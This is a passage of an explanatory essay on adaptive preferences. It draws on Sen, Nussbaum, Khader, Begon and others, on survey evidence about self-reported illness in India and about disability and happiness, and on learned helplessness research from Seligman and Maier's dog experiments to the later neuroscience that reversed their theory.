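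Widows were probably not healthier than widowers. Jensen, in *Caste, Culture, and the Status and Well-Being of Widows in India*, notes that most paid work in rural areas is heavy physical labour, which gets harder with age, and that caste norms often discourage widows from working at all. But these points are about widows in general, and it would take a medical examination to know how ill these particular women were.

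Part of the gap may also come from the widowers. Nussbaum remarks that people who are used to being looked after may feel unusually discontented when their caregiver is gone, and a widower has just lost his wife. Household members also sometimes answer for one another in Indian health surveys. If that happened in 1944, the figure for widows may be low partly because relatives didn't notice or mention that a widow was ill.

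Sen's editorial *Health* (*British Medical Journal*, 2002) makes a similar comparison between Indian states. Kerala had India's highest life expectancy, about 74 years, and nearly all its young people could read. Yet Keralans reported far more illness than people in any other state, even when Sen compared people of the same age. People in Bihar, who died younger and had very poor medical services, reported the least. Americans reported the same illnesses at higher rates than Keralans did. Judged by these reports alone, Bihar would be healthier than Kerala, and Kerala healthier than the United States.

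Sen explains that people with schooling and doctors nearby learn that conditions others accept as a natural part of life can be treated. Doctors can also mistake treatable conditions for natural ones. Ebrahim (2002), in *The medicalisation of old age*, notes that in the 1930s Marjory Warren showed that old people in British workhouse wards had treatable diseases and could recover enough to leave. Ana may likewise blame a sore hip on being 71 and never mention it.

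*Morbidity in India since 1944* (Srinivasan, Muraleedharan and Pratap, 2017) compared national surveys from 1953 to 2014 and found that reported illness stayed well above the national average in Kerala and far below it in Bihar, although the definition of illness changed between surveys. Sen's explanation isn't the only possible one. Good medical care keeps alive people with chronic diseases who would have died in Bihar, so Kerala may really have had more illness at a given age.

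### Not knowing, not complaining, not wanting

Suppose three women have the same lung disease. Asha thinks everyone her age coughs. Bina knows she is ill, but she doesn't tell the interviewer because telling people has never helped. Charu knows she is ill and that a clinic could treat her, but she has accepted the cough and no longer wishes it gone. The interviewer may record all three as healthy. Only Charu has an adaptive preference, and most of the health data cannot distinguish her from the other two.

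*The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India* (Onur and Velamuri, 2018) measured how common Asha's situation is. A survey asked 1,149 people aged 45 to 85 in four states whether a health professional had ever told them that they had high blood pressure or chronic lung disease. Survey staff then took three blood pressure readings and tested people's breathing. Far more people had the diseases than reported a diagnosis. If researchers used the answers instead of the test results to estimate, for example, how much high blood pressure lowers earnings, they would understate the effect by more than 80%.

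Respondents were asked whether a doctor had diagnosed them, so people who had never seen one would truthfully answer no. High blood pressure often has no symptoms, and people may mistake lung disease for something milder. A similar comparison in England found an understatement of 68%, so people outside poor countries are also unaware of these diseases. These results support Sen's view that reports of illness depend on access to doctors. They don't show anything about wants, because someone who doesn't know that her blood pressure is high hasn't adjusted to it.

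Sen's argument seems to imply that disadvantaged people will report less illness than others. Subramanian, Subramanyam and colleagues (2009) tested this in *Are self-reports of health and morbidities in developing countries misleading?*, using three national surveys of India, and found the opposite. The odds of reporting an illness were about one and a half times as high for people with no schooling as for the most educated. They were also more likely to say they had been sick in the past 15 days or the past year, and to rate their health as poor. Srinivasan and colleagues found the same pattern by social and economic status in a 2014 survey.

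This counts against the strong claim that deprivation hides so much illness that the poor look healthier than the rich, but some illness could still be hidden. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 out of 100 people without schooling are ill and half of them say so, while 15 out of 100 graduates are ill and all of them say so. The survey would record 20 ill people in the first group and 15 in the second, which is the pattern Subramanian and colleagues found, even though it missed half the illness among the unschooled.

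Another difference is that Sen compared places with good and bad medical services, whereas Subramanian and colleagues compared people with more and less schooling. Less educated people could report more illness than more educated people within every state, even though Keralans as a whole report more than Biharis. The evidence is mixed even within Kerala. A 2002 study that Srinivasan and colleagues summarise found that the highest-spending Keralans were 41% more likely to report an illness than the lowest-spending, perhaps because they could more easily see a doctor.

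Chen and Mahal (2010), in *Measuring the health of the Indian elderly*, tried to separate how ill people were from how they described it. They compared how 33,940 people aged 60 and over rated their own health with more concrete facts such as hospital stays, chronic illnesses and disabilities. Women in different regions rated similar health differently, which fits Sen's comparison of states. But within each region, neither sex nor schooling made much difference to how people rated similar health. This is some reason to doubt that the widows of 1944 played down their illnesses simply because they were women, although they may have differed from older women fifty years later.

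With this method, researchers can't distinguish a group that is actually healthier from one whose members rate their health a little better than others would at every level of illness. The quiet acceptance Sen describes might well raise ratings in this uniform way.

*Do people with different sociodemographic backgrounds value their health differently?* (Jyani, Prinja and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to measuring wants. Interviewers in five states asked 2,311 adults to imagine living for ten years with particular health problems and to say how many years in perfect health would be just as good. Someone who says seven years values that condition at 0.7. If hardship had taught poor people to put up with illness, they should have given up fewer years to avoid it than better-off people did.

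Schooling and wealth were not among the factors that made a difference, and Jyani and colleagues conclude that social position doesn't explain the inequalities in reported ill health. People who already had an ailment rated the same imagined condition as worse than healthy people did, which is the opposite of what one would expect if they had got used to being ill.

But the state a person lived in did matter, and Sen compared states. Neither Kerala nor Bihar was in the sample. The researchers also excluded 301 interviews because the respondents said they hadn't understood the task, and people with little schooling may have been more likely to be excluded for this reason. Most importantly, judging an imagined illness differs from living with a real one, so a woman might be willing to give up three years of life to avoid an imagined cough and still never wish for treatment for her own.

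### Vasanti, Jayamma and the women of Mahabubnagar

Nussbaum's evidence about wants comes from conversations with women in India. Vasanti stayed for years with a husband who abused her. She hated the abuse and wanted it to end, but she thought putting up with it was part of being a wife, and it didn't occur to her that he was violating her rights. She eventually left him and now helps other battered women report their husbands to the police. Her case resembles Bina's because she lacked the idea that she was entitled to complain.

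Jayamma worked at a brick kiln that paid women less than men for heavier work and denied them promotion. At home, her husband spent his wages on himself while she supported the children and did all the housework. She knew all of this, but it didn't strike her as wrong, and she spent no time wishing for anything else. Her case resembles Charu's, except that Jayamma may never have wanted anything different.

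In the desert outside Mahabubnagar, in Andhra Pradesh, Nussbaum met severely malnourished women whose village had no reliable clean water. Until a government programme arrived, they hadn't considered themselves malnourished or their surroundings unhealthy. Afterwards they asked the local government for clean water, electricity and a health visitor, and they began protecting their food from flies. When Nussbaum asked what had changed most, they answered together, "We are cleaner now." The programme taught them facts, as a doctor could have taught Asha, but it also changed what they thought they could ask for.

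Nussbaum met these women after the programme, so her description of how they used to feel depends on their memories. People who have joined a campaign may remember themselves as more passive than they were. They may also have learned from the organisers what to say to a visitor. But the village needed clean water whether or not the women had been angry about it.

Sen and Nussbaum both conclude that a person's contentment without an option does not show that the option is worthless to her. Her contentment also does not show that she would value the option if she had it. To establish that she would, an observer needs some other way of deciding what matters.

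### Why informed wants are not enough

Nussbaum agrees with utilitarians that counting only informed wants helps when the problem is ignorance. For example, an expert can tell the women of Mahabubnagar that their water is making them ill. But ignorance doesn't explain Jayamma's case, because she already knew what the men at the kiln earned.

The economist John Harsanyi therefore defined a person's true preferences as those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible, and was in the state of mind "most conducive to rational choice". Nussbaum asks what that state of mind would be. It would presumably exclude Vasanti's fear of her husband and Jayamma's belief that unequal shares are a woman's lot. But a theorist who requires people to be free of fear and sure of their own worth has already decided that security and self-respect are good. Harsanyi had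 intended the result to depend only on what people want, and it no longer does.

Nussbaum illustrates this with a group of self-employed women in Gujarat who made videos about their work. Other poor women who watched the videos gained the confidence to learn new things. Nussbaum argues that we call this an improvement in their preferences because we already think confidence and earning a living are good. Videos can also teach women to stay indoors, and nobody would say those videos had revealed the viewers' true preferences.

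The philosopher Richard Brandt tried to avoid this problem with what he called cognitive psychotherapy. In his view, a desire is rational if it survives repeated, careful reflection on the facts, without pressure from authority or any use of evaluative language. He expected such reflection to remove, for example, an aversion to marrying someone of another race, which people learn from their culture and not from experience. But as Nussbaum points out, children may also learn from their culture to hate cruelty and care about the poor. A method that removed everything learned this way would remove too much, and removing only the bad parts would require somebody to judge which parts are bad.

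A defender of informed wants could accept this and openly include the values in the theory. Nussbaum doesn't object, and she thinks a procedure that protects people from intimidation would produce results close to her own. But she doubts that the procedure can work without an account of what people should be able to have.

### A list that doesn't wait for people to ask

Nussbaum's account is a list of central capabilities, things that every citizen should be able to do or be. They include reading, taking part in politics, and seeking work and owning property on equal terms with men. She defends the list by appealing to what a life worthy of human dignity requires, an idea she thinks people from many traditions can share. The list applies whatever people have come to accept. On her account, a society deciding what to guarantee should ignore the fact that someone doesn't want a capability she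 is used to living without, but it should count her wish to keep one she is used to having.

Habit has shaped both preferences, so treating them differently may look arbitrary. Nussbaum answers that the list has its own justification, which doesn't depend on how many people want what is on it, though their wants lend it some support. She argues that women who have learned to read, or gained clean water or legal protection from violence, don't want to go back. By Elster's test, this suggests that they have learned something, because adaptive preferences reverse when circumstances do.

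Nussbaum's evidence for this comes largely from women in self-help groups, and she admits that their stories give an optimistic picture, because women who tried a new life and gave it up are less likely to be in those groups. She accepts that some women return to wearing a veil or leave paid work, but she distinguishes giving up an activity from giving up the option to do it. One Pakistani woman, Hamida Khala, regretted no longer wearing the veil, yet she strongly opposed a campaign to make every woman wear one.

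Nussbaum has also changed the list in response to what people told her. She gave property rights a more prominent place after learning how much they mattered to women in India. She included the ability to live in relation to animals and nature because Scandinavian colleagues insisted on it, though some South Asian colleagues thought it a luxury when people were suffering. She remains unsure about this item, partly because people seem to get used to living with or without nature, and such wants look like the reversible ones Elster describes.

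Terlazzo (2014), in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, complains that Nussbaum relies on the concept of an adaptive preference without defining it clearly. Nussbaum may not need a definition to decide what to guarantee, because she only has to know what a want is for. Elster has to know how a want arose before he can discount it, and someone observing Ana rarely knows that. If being able to leave home belongs on Nussbaum's list, Ana should have a working lift whether she adapted to staying in or never much liked going out.

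No list of central capabilities would include the Saturday market. Nussbaum's list also guarantees options without requiring anyone to use them, which is her answer to the charge of paternalism. Once the lift works and Ana knows she can use it, the owner has done his part. But a neighbour wondering whether to keep inviting her to the market still needs to know why she says no.

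## When acceptance should be taken at its word

If Ana turns down a neighbour's invitation to the market, he may decide that she refused only because she spent two years without a lift, and then keep inviting her or get her sister to persuade her. Calling a preference adaptive gives other people a reason to disregard it. Some philosophers share Sen and Nussbaum's concern about deprivation but think outsiders use this reason far too readily, often on people who know exactly what they are doing.

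### What follows from calling someone less autonomous

We usually defer to an adult's decisions about her own life because we regard her as autonomous, which roughly means that the decisions are her own. Many feminist philosophers hold that oppression takes autonomy away. Some of them hold that a person is autonomous only if she has decent options and nobody dominates her. *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy* (Khader, 2020) rejects these accounts. Under them, if two women reflected on their lives with equal care, the more oppressed one would still count as less autonomous. That would remove the usual objection to overruling her.

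Khader worries that overruling oppressed people tends to leave them worse off, because they may depend on the custom that reformers want to abolish and can often see effects of a reform that outsiders miss. She doesn't treat non-interference as an absolute rule.

Khader's shorter essay *What Should Feminists Want from a Conception of Autonomy?* gives the example of a teenage girl who accepts the husband her parents propose. She may dream of a career, but girls who finish school where she lives can't get decent jobs, and marriage offers some security. An official who thinks the choice isn't really hers has little reason to ask why she made it. He may run a campaign to raise girls' ambitions when the trouble is a lack of jobs or violence at the school. He may also think he is making her freer by preventing the marriage, though she would then have neither a husband's income nor a job.

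Khader therefore defines adaptive preferences without mentioning autonomy. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of her 2011 book, *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, quotes the definition, which has three parts. The preference is inconsistent with basic flourishing, the person formed it in conditions that were bad for flourishing, and we believe she might change it if she examined it and lived in better conditions. The first part does not fit Ana's refusal of the market, since people can flourish without markets. If she stopped seeing her doctor because she no longer cared to leave the flat, the first two parts would fit, and the third would depend on a prediction about whether she might change her mind. The second part does not fit someone with a comfortable life who takes up a dangerous sport.

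Even when a preference fits every part of the definition, Khader concludes only that a public institution has reason to talk with the person, not that anyone should overrule her. The institution starts from a deliberately vague idea of flourishing and works out with her what flourishing would mean in her life and what stands in the way.

The reviewer agrees with much of this but thinks one step is a mistake. Khader argues that calling people non-autonomous has bad effects, and concludes that their preferences are not failures of autonomy. But a diagnosis can be true even if people misuse it. One answer, from Khader's 2020 article, is that "autonomy" is a technical term used mainly to identify when paternalism is wrong, so it makes sense to choose the definition that does this best. This seems right for deciding whether to interfere with the girl's marriage, but it doesn't help much with Elster's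 question of whether the fox's indifference to the grapes is his own.

### Choosing a bundle

The reviewer also asks why Khader would call a preference adaptive when a person has made a reasonable choice under bad conditions. Khader warns against this confusion, which she calls "psychologizing the structural". A woman who depends on her husband for money and safety may have unprotected sex with him even though he might have HIV. She doesn't prefer the risk, and she still values herself.

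In *Minds of Their Own*, Narayan (2002) makes the case in more detail with the Pirzada women, who wear the burqa and live in seclusion. According to Khader, their income depends partly on a shrine that draws visitors because the women are visibly pure. Narayan thinks that outsiders tend to imagine such a woman either as a prisoner who veils only because she is forced to, or as a dupe who agrees with every part of the custom.

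The women she describes are neither. They complain that the burqa makes them faint in hot weather and trip into drains, and they joke that they look like water buffaloes. They know that seclusion has deprived them of schooling, and call themselves "frogs in a well". They also say that under a burqa a woman can run out without changing her old clothes, or go to the cinema when her husband thinks she is at the bazaar. For many of them the burqa is part of who they are, and going without it would be more uncomfortable than the heat. They care about their reputations and about what their older relatives think.

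Narayan says that these women choose a bundle of things, some wanted and some not, without the power to take it apart. She calls this "bargaining with patriarchy", after the title of Kandiyoti (1988). Counting burqas in the street would give the same number whether the wearers were prisoners, dupes or bargainers. The count shows what the women have to put up with, but not what they would choose if they could pick the parts separately.

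Ana may be turning down a bundle too. Suppose the only bus back from the market leaves at six in the evening. When she stays at home, she turns down a morning at the stalls followed by an afternoon waiting on a bench. Her neighbours can't tell from this whether she would go for just the morning.

*Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, a 2017 article about poor women in developing countries, argues that people who are reconciled to a bad situation may still prefer a better one, even if they don't actively long for it or do anything to get it. On this view, genuine adaptive preferences exist but are rarer than many writers suggest, and they probably don't explain most of the choices that strike privileged observers as deformed.

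Narayan opposes laws that ban customs like veiling. A ban takes away everything that comes with the custom, including the parts the woman wanted, and exposes her to the police. When the question is whether the state may coerce someone, Narayan would count a choice as autonomous if a normal adult made it without outright coercion, even under heavy social pressure. By this standard Jayamma, who saw nothing wrong in the unequal pay at her brick kiln, was autonomous. The standard only protects people from being forced, so it is less generous than it sounds. Narayan supports giving women schooling, jobs and legal rights so that they can bargain for more, and Jayamma's autonomy would be no argument against raising her wages.

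### Two things "adaptive" can mean

We can respect someone's acceptance of how she is treated without letting it excuse that treatment. The philosopher Jessica Begon explains why in *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015). She thinks writers use the term for two different faults. A well-being adaptive preference is a poor guide to the person's own interests, usually because it formed irrationally, as the fox's did. A justice adaptive preference is a poor guide to what she, or anybody else, is entitled to. A preference can have either fault without the other.

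| | Good guide to what people are entitled to | Poor guide to what people are entitled to |
|---|---|---|
| **Good guide to the person's own interests** | A hungry man wants enough to eat | A widow accepts going hungry so that her children can eat |
| **Poor guide to the person's own interests** | The fox rejects the grapes | A kidnap victim has grown fond of her captor and doesn't want to leave |

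The widow's case matters most because it separates the two faults in someone who is really deprived. She may love her children more than her own comfort, and if they grow up healthy they can look after her. Given what she has, her preference is sensible, and persuading her to eat first might leave her worse off. But a government that sent doctors elsewhere because widows don't complain would be treating her badly. When it plans clinics, it can ignore her contentment without thinking her foolish.

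Utilitarians can't easily draw this distinction, since for them what a person is entitled to depends directly on her interests. Begon's proposal is for theories such as Nussbaum's, but it would change how Nussbaum decides whose views count. Because Nussbaum judges a preference by its content, people who disagree with her list lose their say in it. Begon instead asks whether people have had the chance to do what they reject. If a monk who entered his order after an ordinary life rejects comfort, his view counts. A woman with no chance to earn her own living may say that women don't need that chance, but her view doesn't yet count as evidence about what women should be guaranteed.

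In a later handbook chapter, *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, Begon works out how to respond to different cases. A disabled student may avoid university because the universities she knows treat disabled people badly, though she would gladly attend one that didn't. Only her choice has adapted, so the remedy is to change the university, and she can help to say how. Another student may have absorbed the idea that university isn't for people like her. An accessible campus may not be enough for her, because she also needs to be able to imagine herself there. Begon recommends discussion alongside new options.

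*The Importance of Disambiguating Adaptive States in Development Theory and Practice* (2020) proposes splitting the term further, into beliefs, choices, desires and values. The split matters because changing some of these is harder on the person than changing others. If Ana believes that the lift is still broken, a neighbour can correct her in a minute. If she has come to hold that a respectable widow stays at home, arguing her out of it could put her in conflict with herself and people she loves, which the article warns can cause serious distress.

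Khader objected to accounts like Elster's because they imply that people with adaptive preferences reflect less than everyone else. Begon replies that nobody need feel insulted, because nearly everybody has preferences with causes they couldn't accept, and oppressed people are just more likely to have adapted in matters of justice. She calls all these preferences non-autonomous, but says that the fault often lies in a person's circumstances and not in her ability to think. In her essay, Khader anticipates this reply and doubts that it works, since most people hear "not autonomous" as a remark about somebody's mind. Their disagreement is largely about how officials will use the term. They nearly agree on what to do for the widow, because both would improve her situation and ask her how.

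### Contentment with a disabled life

Many disabled people say their lives go well. Some refuse cures, and some march in Disability Pride parades. Many people without disabilities find this hard to believe, since they regard becoming disabled as one of the worst things that could happen to them. They can keep that opinion by explaining the contentment as an adaptive preference, a case of sour grapes.

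Barnes (2009), in *Disability and adaptive preference*, objects that this begs the question. As Begon reports her argument, Barnes takes Nussbaum's theory to say that a physical disability is the absence of a basic good, such as bodily health. A person who is happy with her disabled life then prefers something worse, so her preference looks adaptive. But the observer has assumed that her life is worse, which was the point in dispute, before listening to her. Marsh (2019), in *What's Wrong with “You Say You're Happy, but ... ” Reasoning?*, quotes Barnes's comparison with the 1950s, when most people thought it common sense that being gay was less good than being straight. An observer then could have dismissed every contented gay person in the same way.

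Barnes needs some other way to tell when contentment is suspect, because she agrees that a kidnap victim's is. In 2009 she relied on where the preference comes from. The kidnap victim's attachment results from a wrong that somebody did to her, whereas Barnes treats disability, like being female or gay, as a fact about the person herself. Begon thinks this distinction is hard to maintain. If a woman can't walk and has no wheelchair, her body stops her from getting about, but once she has a wheelchair, the steps at the library stop her. Barnes later suggested looking for signs of a clear disconnect between the preference and the rest of the person's life, such as fear or anxiety. Begon answers that women who have fully absorbed everyday sexism may feel no such conflict.

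The best-known evidence is *The Disability Paradox* (1999), in which Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger interviewed 153 people with disabilities. Of those with serious disabilities, 54.3% described their quality of life as good or excellent, far more than most onlookers would expect. Interviews like these can't show how the same people felt earlier in their lives, or whether more contented people are more likely to agree to talk.

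Panel studies survey the same people year after year, so they can compare happiness before and after someone becomes disabled. In *Long-Term Disability Is Associated With Lasting Changes in Subjective Well-Being*, Richard Lucas (2007) followed 679 people in Germany for an average of about seven years before and seven years after they became disabled, and 272 people in Britain for a shorter time. Their happiness fell by between 0.40 and 1.27 standard deviations and recovered little. A fall of one standard deviation would take someone from the middle of the population to below about 84% of it. In *Does Happiness Adapt?*, Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee (2008) also used British panel data but found that people recovered more, between 30% and 50% of the loss, depending on how severe the disability was.

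These averages don't support the claim that becoming disabled makes no lasting difference to how people rate their lives. They also give little support to the sour grapes explanation. If people reliably talked themselves into contentment with whatever happened to them, their ratings should have recovered, but respondents who still rate their lives lower after seven years can evidently tell that something is worse.

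It remains unclear what gets worse when people become disabled. A satisfaction score doesn't separate the effects of pain from those of losing a job or facing stairs they can't climb. People may also use a ten-point scale differently after becoming disabled. And because panel studies follow people who become disabled while taking part, they provide little evidence about people born deaf, who never lost their hearing.

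### Accepting a body and accepting a staircase

Suppose Tomás, a wheelchair user on the fourth floor of Ana's building, tells a researcher that his life is a nine out of ten and that he wouldn't take a pill to make him walk. During the two years without a lift, he phoned the owner every day. These attitudes are consistent because he accepts his body but not being shut in. The owner would be wrong to conclude from his rating that the lift didn't matter, as would a doctor who concluded from the calls that he secretly wanted to walk.

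Begon quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson on the same difference in what deaf people ask for. They insist that sign language is as good as speech and that a good life can do without music, rather than demanding compensation for being unable to hear. Barnes likewise quotes Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, on a world of touch that "breathes and throbs with life". By contrast, Begon notes, few disabled people claim that stigma and isolation are among the good things about being disabled.

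Begon concludes that Nussbaum's theory doesn't have to discount people like Tomás. Nussbaum's list includes using one's senses, but a dignified life doesn't require all five. The list might include mobility, but it needn't include walking. Someone who values her life as a deaf person therefore doesn't reject anything the theory guarantees. The case would be different if she had never had a chance of a decent job and said that work doesn't matter. She would then be accepting a restriction, and Begon would not let that count against anyone's claim to work until they had been able to get some.

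Begon accepts an awkward consequence of this. If a society removed every barrier that deaf people face, it would no longer owe them a cure for deafness, even though some would want one. She compares those who would to people who would like to be better looking.

Chronic pain and severe paralysis take away important options in any society, even one that has changed its buildings and attitudes. Begon thinks that people who have come to terms with these conditions rarely deny that moving freely or being free of pain is valuable, though she knows of no research on this. If some did deny it, she would trust them about their own lives but not let them decide what everyone else is entitled to. Barnes's objection to setting aside people's testimony because of their condition still applies, though only to the narrower question of entitlements.

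### How to recognise a settled acceptance

The critics still need some way to recognise when a person has adapted. Their proposals overlap, and the most common requirement for trusting a person's acceptance is that she knows what she is turning down. Begon requires some experience of it, not just a description. If Tomás lost the use of his legs at thirty, he has lived both with and without the use of them, unlike the visitor who pities him. A woman born deaf can't compare deafness with hearing from experience, but neither can her hearing critic. An outsider can check much of this by asking.

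She also needs a real chance to choose otherwise. The outsider can try the lift, measure the kerbs and look up the buses. It is harder for him to find out whether a choice would make other people think less of her, as the Pirzada women's worries about reputation show, and he has to rely on her to tell him. Terlazzo adds that an option must be "live", meaning that the person can reasonably see herself taking it, given her present values and ambitions, which nobody can see from outside. If the residents of an accessible building don't go out, they may be content indoors, or they may no longer think of themselves as people who go out.

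The last mark is that the acceptance lasts after the option opens. Khader's account points to this mark, since she expects an adaptive preference to disappear when conditions improve, and it resembles Elster's test of sending the farm worker back to the farm. An outsider can observe it directly, but only by opening the option, waiting, and seeing the person use it. If Ana has stayed in for six months since the repair, her refusal looks stable, but it would look the same if she were afraid of falling and had never tried going out. If she goes to the market with her sister on four or five Saturdays and then says she prefers her balcony, the neighbour has about as good a reason to believe her as he will ever get, and he should stop asking.

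When nobody can make an option available, as with a paralysis that medicine can't treat, we can't check whether the person would take it. An outsider may suspect that she has adapted, but has no better evidence about her life than what she says about it.

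## Learned helplessness: when trying stops

If Ana has stayed in since the repair only because she expects to fall, she may be showing learned helplessness. The idea comes from experiments on dogs in the 1960s. The psychologists who ran them later changed their minds about what the dogs had learned.

### The dogs that stopped jumping

Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania noticed by accident that dogs given electric shocks in a harness later failed to escape shocks in a box, even though they only had to jump over a barrier. In *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock*, Seligman and Maier (1967) tested whether the cause was the shocks themselves or the dogs' inability to stop them.

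They compared three groups of eight dogs. Each dog in the escape group hung in a hammock and received 64 shocks to its hind feet, about 90 seconds apart. It could end a shock by pressing a panel beside its head, and all eight dogs learned to do so. The dogs in the "yoked" group received the same number of equally strong shocks, each lasting as long as the matching shock had lasted on average in the escape group. But pressing their panels did nothing, and they typically stopped trying after about 30 shocks. The third group received no shocks at this stage.

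A day later, Seligman and Maier put every dog in a box with a shoulder-high barrier across the middle. Each dog had ten trials. In each trial, the lights dimmed, and ten seconds later a shock came through the floor. It lasted until the dog jumped the barrier or 50 seconds had passed.

| Treatment on the first day | Average failures to escape, out of 10 | Dogs that failed at least 9 times |
|---|---|---|
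| Shocks the dog could end | 2.63 | 0 of 8 |
| The same shocks, which the dog could not end | 7.25 | 6 of 8 |
| No shocks | 2.25 | 1 of 8 |

Seligman and Maier needed the escape group to separate the effect of pain from the effect of having no control, because the yoked dogs differed from the unshocked ones in both. The escape dogs received as much shock as the yoked dogs but did about as well in the box as dogs that had received none. The two shocked groups differed only in whether a dog's own action ended the shock.

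An earlier experiment had tested another possible explanation, that the yoked dogs learned in the harness that keeping still made the shock hurt less. The researchers paralysed dogs with the drug curare during the harness shocks, so the dogs couldn't learn to hold any particular posture. These dogs still failed to escape later, while dogs that received the drug without shocks escaped normally. Dogs also failed to escape when the researchers made the shocks in the box much stronger, so they hadn't simply got used to shocks.

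The groups were small. Seligman and Maier also excluded two dogs that never learned to use the panel, which could have made the escape group look more capable than it was. They later tested one of these dogs in the box, and it escaped normally. The other was too ill to test.

These experiments hurt the animals. One dog died during the harness shocks, and a dog that never jumped received 500 seconds of shock in a single session in the box.

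### What counts as control

Seligman and Maier needed a definition of control that didn't depend on what a dog feels. They compared the chance of an outcome if the animal does something with the chance of the same outcome if it doesn't. Tafet and Ortiz Alonso (2025), in *Learned helplessness and learned controllability*, express this as a difference:

controllability = (chance of the outcome if you act) − (chance of the outcome if you don't)

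Suppose the heating in Ana's flat fails on 30 days. On 20 of them she rings the owner, and the heating is back by evening on 6. On the other 10 she doesn't ring, and it is back by evening on 3. The chance that it comes back by evening is 0.3 either way, so her control over the heating is 0.3 − 0.3 = 0. She could easily believe that ringing works, because the heating came back six times after she rang. To see that it doesn't, she has to notice how often the heating comes back when she doesn't ring.

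Now suppose the owner hires a caretaker who answers the telephone. The heating comes back by evening on 80% of the days when Ana rings and 10% of the days when she doesn't, so her control has risen to 0.7. But if she has given up ringing, she sees only the 10%, and things seem to her to have got worse.

A negative difference also counts as control, because she could get what she wants by not acting. An outcome is uncontrollable only if the difference is zero for everything she could do.

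According to the original theory, the yoked dogs learned that nothing they did affected the shock, and they expected the same in the shuttle box. This expectation gave them less reason to try and made them slow to learn from success. Some occasionally jumped the barrier, which ended the shock, but on later trials they went back to sitting through it.

### The explanations people give for failing

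Hiroto (1974), in *Locus of Control and Learned Helplessness*, repeated the experiment with 96 students and an unpleasantly loud tone. One group heard 30 bursts of the tone and could stop each one by pressing a button. A second group also heard the tone, but their button did nothing, although the instructions said they could do something to stop it. The rest went straight to the test, in which everyone could stop the tone by sliding a knob to the correct side of a box. Students whose button had done nothing failed to stop it on more than half of the 18 trials, compared with 13% for those whose button had worked and 11% for those who had heard no earlier bursts.

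Hiroto's groups were less well matched than the dogs. Students with a dead button heard five seconds of noise each time, while those with a working button heard 1.4 seconds on average, so the longer exposure could explain some of the difference. Hiroto thought this unlikely because both groups rated the noise about equally unpleasant.

Beliefs about control also mattered. Hiroto had chosen students who scored unusually high or low on a questionnaire about whether their own actions or outside forces determine what happens to them. Those who credited outside forces were slower to stop the tone, regardless of their earlier experience with the button. Students who were told that the test was a guessing game rather than a test of skill were also slower.

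Hiroto and Seligman (1975) then found that helplessness could spread from one kind of task to a quite different one. But it didn't always spread or last, and the theory couldn't explain when it would. The theory also didn't distinguish people who think nobody could solve a problem from people who think only they can't. *Learned Helplessness in Humans* (Abramson, Seligman and Teasdale, 1978) revised the theory to address both difficulties.

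Their examples are a father who can't save his child from incurable leukaemia and a student who fails however hard he works. Both give up. The father believes that nobody could have done better, while the student believes that others can pass and that he is stupid. Abramson and colleagues argue that people who find themselves helpless ask why, and that their answer determines what they expect next. They classify the answers by whether the cause lies in the person, whether it will last, and how much of life it affects. The theory's predictions for Ana depend on how she explains the two years indoors.

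| Ana's explanation | What the theory predicts |
|---|---|
| "The owner neglected the lift." | Her helplessness concerns this lift and should fade once it works reliably |
| "Nobody in this city bothers about old people." | It should last and spread to buses, clinics and shops, but without lowering her opinion of herself |
| "I'm too frail to manage on my own." | It should last, spread to anything that takes strength, and lower her opinion of herself |

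The revision explains a result that had puzzled researchers. People made helpless in an experiment still said that success at the next task depended on skill, although the old theory implied that they should see it as luck. They may have thought that other people had the skill. The revision also suggests different remedies. Abramson and colleagues quote the psychologist Albert Bandura, who argued that people who doubt their own ability need to develop it, whereas people who think the world won't respond need the world to change. Walking practice would do little for Ana if she were confident on her feet but expected the lift to strand her in the street.

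### The theory turned round

The original theory did not easily explain why helplessness could fade within two days. Dogs given inescapable shocks failed to escape in the box a day later, but other dogs that waited 48 hours escaped normally. If they had learned that trying was useless, they shouldn't have forgotten it so quickly. The effect lasted when a dog had already failed in the box. Seligman and Maier retested the six worst yoked dogs after a week, and five of them again failed on every trial.

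In 2016, Maier and Seligman concluded that their theory was backwards. Passivity is the unlearned response to prolonged bad events, and animals avoid it by learning that they have control. Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023), in *From helplessness to controllability*, set out the evidence, most of it from male rats that received shocks to the tail. Some could end each shock by turning a wheel, while others received identical shocks that they couldn't end.

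The account centres on two parts of the brain. One is the dorsal raphe nucleus, a small cluster of cells in the brainstem, about a third of which produce the chemical messenger serotonin. Prolonged shock excites the serotonin-producing cells, which then release serotonin in regions that increase fear and inhibit escape. The regions that excite these cells respond equally strongly whether or not the rat can stop the shock.

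The medial prefrontal cortex, near the midline at the front of the brain, works with deeper regions to detect that the rat's own action is ending the shock. It then signals inhibitory cells in the dorsal raphe nucleus, which quieten the serotonin cells. A rat without control never gets this signal, so its serotonin cells stay highly active. They remain oversensitive for only a few days afterwards, which explains why the helplessness wears off.

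Researchers tested this by silencing or activating the prefrontal cortex. When they silenced it, rats still learned to end the shocks by turning a wheel, but later behaved as helplessly as rats that had had no control. When they activated it in rats that couldn't stop the shocks, those rats later escaped well. So whether a rat benefits in this way depends on what its prefrontal cortex does, and not just on whether it had control.

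Learning the right action doesn't always protect an animal from helplessness. Animals can learn an action as a means to a result, paying attention to whether it works, or as a habit that a situation triggers. Control protected rats only when they learned to turn the wheel as a means to a result. Female rats turned it as well as males did, but their brain activity suggested habit, and control didn't protect them. Control did protect them when researchers blocked a dopamine receptor in the prefrontal cortex, which shifted their learning away from habit. Researchers built the theory largely on male rats, so it may need changing before it applies to anyone else. The commentary *Is Learned Helplessness Learned* also argues that the evidence for the reversal is still insufficient.

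Under the original theory, two years of ringing the owner taught Ana that nothing she does will help, and she has to unlearn it. Under the revised theory, she may have drawn no such conclusion. The long, miserable restriction could have made her passive by itself, and nothing since has shown her that she can affect what happens. Either way, she has no expectation that trying will work, so an observer would see the same thing.

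### Looking for the circuit in people

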